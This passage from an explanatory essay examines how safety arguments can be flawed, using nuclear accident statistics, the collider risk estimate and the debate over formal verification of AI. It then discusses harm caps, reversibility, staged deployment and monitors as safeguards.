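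A flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is real, as a later case shows. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists estimated that its chance of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival of natural collisions, but nobody would have been alive to observe the opposite result. Their corrected analysis put the risk below $10^{-12}$ per year.

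### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a long-run test of this kind of model. Since the 1970s, engineers have used fault trees and similar diagrams to estimate the core-damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer serious damage. The estimates matter a great deal for policy because, in a fleet of 400 reactors, a frequency of $10^{-4}$ per reactor-year means a major accident every 25 years, while $10^{-6}$ means one every 2,500 years (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*).

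Estimates for individual plants have mostly been between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) calculate that the higher figure implies about one core-damage event in the history of nuclear power, but they count three to five. They also count two to four large releases of radioactivity, when about 0.1 would be expected. They warn that counts this small can't support broad conclusions.

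The result also depends on what counts as an accident. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) notes that no authoritative public record of accidents exists. The table shows four ways of counting them and, for each, the chance of seeing at least as many as were counted if accidents were independent and their true frequency were $10^{-4}$.

| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Frequency | Chance at $10^{-4}$ |
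|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 32% |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 19% |
| The same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2% |
| All partial or total core melts in grid-connected reactors | 11 | 14,400 | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | under 1 in a million |

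Bad luck could easily explain the first two rows. The last two exaggerate the evidence against the models, because one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns. Counting them as one event would still leave nine events in the last row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 50,000. However, that row includes early reactors that differed greatly from later ones. The record has also grown to around 20,000 reactor-years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Five accidents over that total would give a frequency of $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ per reactor-year.

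Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, uses the count of eleven and finds that the models and the record differ by a factor of 10 to 100. He also describes a possible defence of the models, but it depends on an arithmetic slip of the kind Ord and colleagues describe. Experts had put the upper limit for one American plant at $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, which he converts to one accident every 769 reactor-years, so the observed rate of one every 1,300 seems to fall within the limit. The correct conversion is one every 7,700 reactor-years, which makes the observed rate about six times the limit.

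The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission disputes the comparison. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, object that pooling the world's reactors treats them as interchangeable, although designs and sites differ and operators have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. Recent estimates for 61 American units average about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly half the level estimated in the 1990s. The objection is reasonable for a decision about one plant, but it also makes the estimates very hard to test, because if every plant is unique and keeps changing, no accident record will be long enough to check its estimate.

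Near misses partly solve this problem. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) added up the probabilities that each recorded near miss would have ended in core damage. By this measure, the frequency of core damage in the United States fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and now supports estimates below $10^{-4}$. This is the best evidence that current models are roughly right. But the probabilities for individual near misses come from the same kind of model, and Wheatley and colleagues report that the regulator's models did not capture 30% of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010.

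### Why moving the unknown can be progress

A written assumption is easier to check than a bare belief that the system is safe. Regulators can't wait for enough meltdowns to test a core-damage frequency, but they can test the pump and valve failure rates used to calculate it. Siu and colleagues report that operating records generally agreed with the rates used in the models. Early expert guesses about how often accident sequences begin were too pessimistic. If the parts behave as predicted and the whole does not, the error is probably in how the model treats parts failing together or in something it leaves out.

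Critics can also find a hidden assumption by reading the model. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, show that the usual calculation multiplies the rate of dangerous events by the fraction of time that the protections are down. This works only if the two are unrelated. Suppose storms occupy 1% of the year. Dangerous events arrive at a rate of 20 a year during storms and one a year otherwise, while the protections are down 5% of the time in storms and 0.1% otherwise. Multiplying the averages gives

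$$1.19 \times 0.00149 \approx 0.0018$$

accidents per year, but the true figure is

$$0.99 \times 1 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 20 \times 0.05 \approx 0.011 ,$$

about six times higher. Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't use the measure because it is biased towards safety. The bias could run the other way if operators did their maintenance in quiet periods, but either way an engineer can now look at the maintenance log and find out.

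Analysts' list of accidents can also grow without a catastrophe. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, they developed detailed models of fires. Analysis alone led them to add accidents during shutdown, which a French study had calculated could be as likely as accidents at full power.

Independent arguments reduce this uncertainty further. Suppose the company has two arguments for a risk of $10^{-9}$, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail with probability $10^{-6}$, and the total risk in Ord and colleagues' example falls from $10^{-6}$ to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. But if there is a one-in-10,000 chance that both arguments share a flaw, the total is about $10^{-7}$. A second team therefore lowers the estimate much less if it uses the same description of the warehouse as the first team than if it starts from different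 evidence.

### What the list leaves out

We can't use these checks to test the failure rate of a component missing from the model, or to monitor an assumption that nobody noticed making. Lévêque compares this to drawing from an urn that holds balls of unspecified colours. If we knew that the urn held only red, white and black balls, we could divide the probability among those colours, but we can't assign a probability to a colour we haven't thought of. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessments typically don't quantify unknown unknowns, so even the published uncertainty ranges leave them out.

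Fukushima shows that the evidence is mixed. According to Lévêque, a Japanese institute had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 near the plant at less than 1 in 50,000 per year, although historians had found six on that coast since 869, or about one every 200 years. That estimate was explicit, and anybody could have checked it. But safety studies generally assumed that a plant would regain power within 24 hours. The earthquake cut off the grid, the tsunami flooded the backup pumps, and the plant had no electricity for 11 days. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* attributes 95% of reactor risk to causes outside the plant, where a model of its machinery is least complete.

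A precise result can also make people trust a model more than they should. Lévêque complains of an "obsession with single numbers", which people remember long after they have forgotten the uncertainty and the weaknesses the study was meant to find. A model's size can have the same effect. The risk model for Switzerland's Leibstadt plant has millions of accident sequences and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, so very few people can judge what it omits.

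AI can now write formal models quickly, and these can look sound without being true. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared 135 AI-written models of games with reference versions. All but one passed the mechanical checks, yet only 28 matched the reference exactly. On games, the AI tended to add structure that the games didn't have. On open-ended situations, most of the AI models left out relevant things, such as a person with a stake in the outcome. Even a planner that reasons perfectly from such a model will miscalculate safety.

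### The dispute over formal guarantees for AI

The same disagreement appears in the debate about guaranteed safe AI. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why.

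A threat model is also a list, and can omit the same things. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that their method at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is only a partial answer, because a formal model takes much more work than a list of threats, and the work is worthwhile only if the danger lies in the cases the model covers.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in a paper, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general, human-level abilities). Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have in symbolic form, and that even with complete rules, gathering data accurate enough to apply them would be very hard.

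Omohundro answers that engineers need formal models at several levels. For a self-driving car, the models would have to cover more than braking, because criminals might take over many cars to block roads or cause crashes. This makes the list of hazards longer and probably better, but each new level needs its own model of how people and machines behave, which Dickson doubts anyone can write. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes extracting what a neural network has learned into code that a computer can verify, and running that code instead of the network. If this works, engineers would no longer have to trust a network that nobody understands, but they would still have to specify what the code must never do and what kind of world it will run in.

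Dickson's objection is strongest against claims about the whole physical world and weakest against claims about software, whose rules people wrote. It is also weaker against Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow for errors in the world model but still need evidence of how likely those errors are.

### Measures that need no probability

Engineers can also reduce the damage from a flawed argument without estimating how likely the flaw is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives an example of a safety goal without a number: "no single failure shall cause loss of life". To apply it, the warehouse engineers suppose that each component fails in turn and check that nobody could die. A battery that powers all three safeguards breaks the rule, however rarely its voltage drops, but the engineers still have to notice that the safeguards share it.

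Capping the harm works against some unknown causes as well as known ones. A 500-kilogram robot carries 1,000 joules of energy at 2 metres per second but about 63 at half a metre per second, whether it hits somebody because of low sun, a strange pattern on a box or something nobody has thought of. If lower speeds and racks bolted to the floor cut the largest possible loss from 1,000,000 to 10,000, the unsafe robot from the two-world proof would lose an average of 100 per day episode instead of 10,000, even though the company would know no more about the robot's faults.

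A cap is also valuable when losses have a heavy tail. In the 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that Sornette and colleagues studied, a loss ten times larger was only about five times rarer. If that pattern continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite. Capping losses at 1,000 times the smallest one in the pattern, instead of a million times, would cut the average about ninefold.

The cap still relies on knowing what can do harm, because slowing the robot does not protect anyone from a battery fire. But the list of things in a warehouse that can kill someone, such as heavy loads, moving machines and batteries, is much shorter than the list of ways each could go wrong.

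A cap costs money, so the company has to decide when an unproven danger justifies one. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. The standard objection is that this would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a worse disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to. A battery fire does have a known mechanism, so the company can reasonably pay to limit it without first agreeing on its probability.

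Preferring reversible actions limits harm in a similar way, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time. If a robot leaves a pallet in front of a fire exit, the mistake is easy to undo only before a fire starts. An agent that chooses reversible actions for itself also has to judge reversibility from its own world model, so it would misjudge this action if its model didn't include the fire exit.

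Slow expansion limits how many robots can fail before anyone learns of a fault. If a date error makes every robot dangerous on 29 February, ten robots could cause ten accidents that day and 1,000 robots could cause 1,000. This benefit doesn't depend on the Bayesian argument for staged deployment, but it requires the fleet to meet the dangerous condition while it is still small. A company that starts with ten robots in March and has 1,000 by the following winter gets no such protection from a leap-day fault.

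Finally, a monitor can stop the system when an assumption fails, which lowers $P(X \mid \neg A)$. If the monitor caught 99% of failures in time, the second term in the example would fall from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that would check and correct their own models in this way as they work, but this is a research programme and not yet a working system.

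Engineers can fairly easily monitor an assumption they have written down, such as a minimum braking force. For the rest, they can use a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when a situation looks unlike the training data. But they have to define "unlike". A detector that compares camera images will miss a film of oil that doesn't show up in them. A detector that checks 20 yes-or-no features one at a time will miss a new combination of a wet floor, a person and low sun if each has occurred before. The engineers could make it flag every new combination, but most possible combinations never occurred in training, so the robot might stop so often that its operators switch the detector off.
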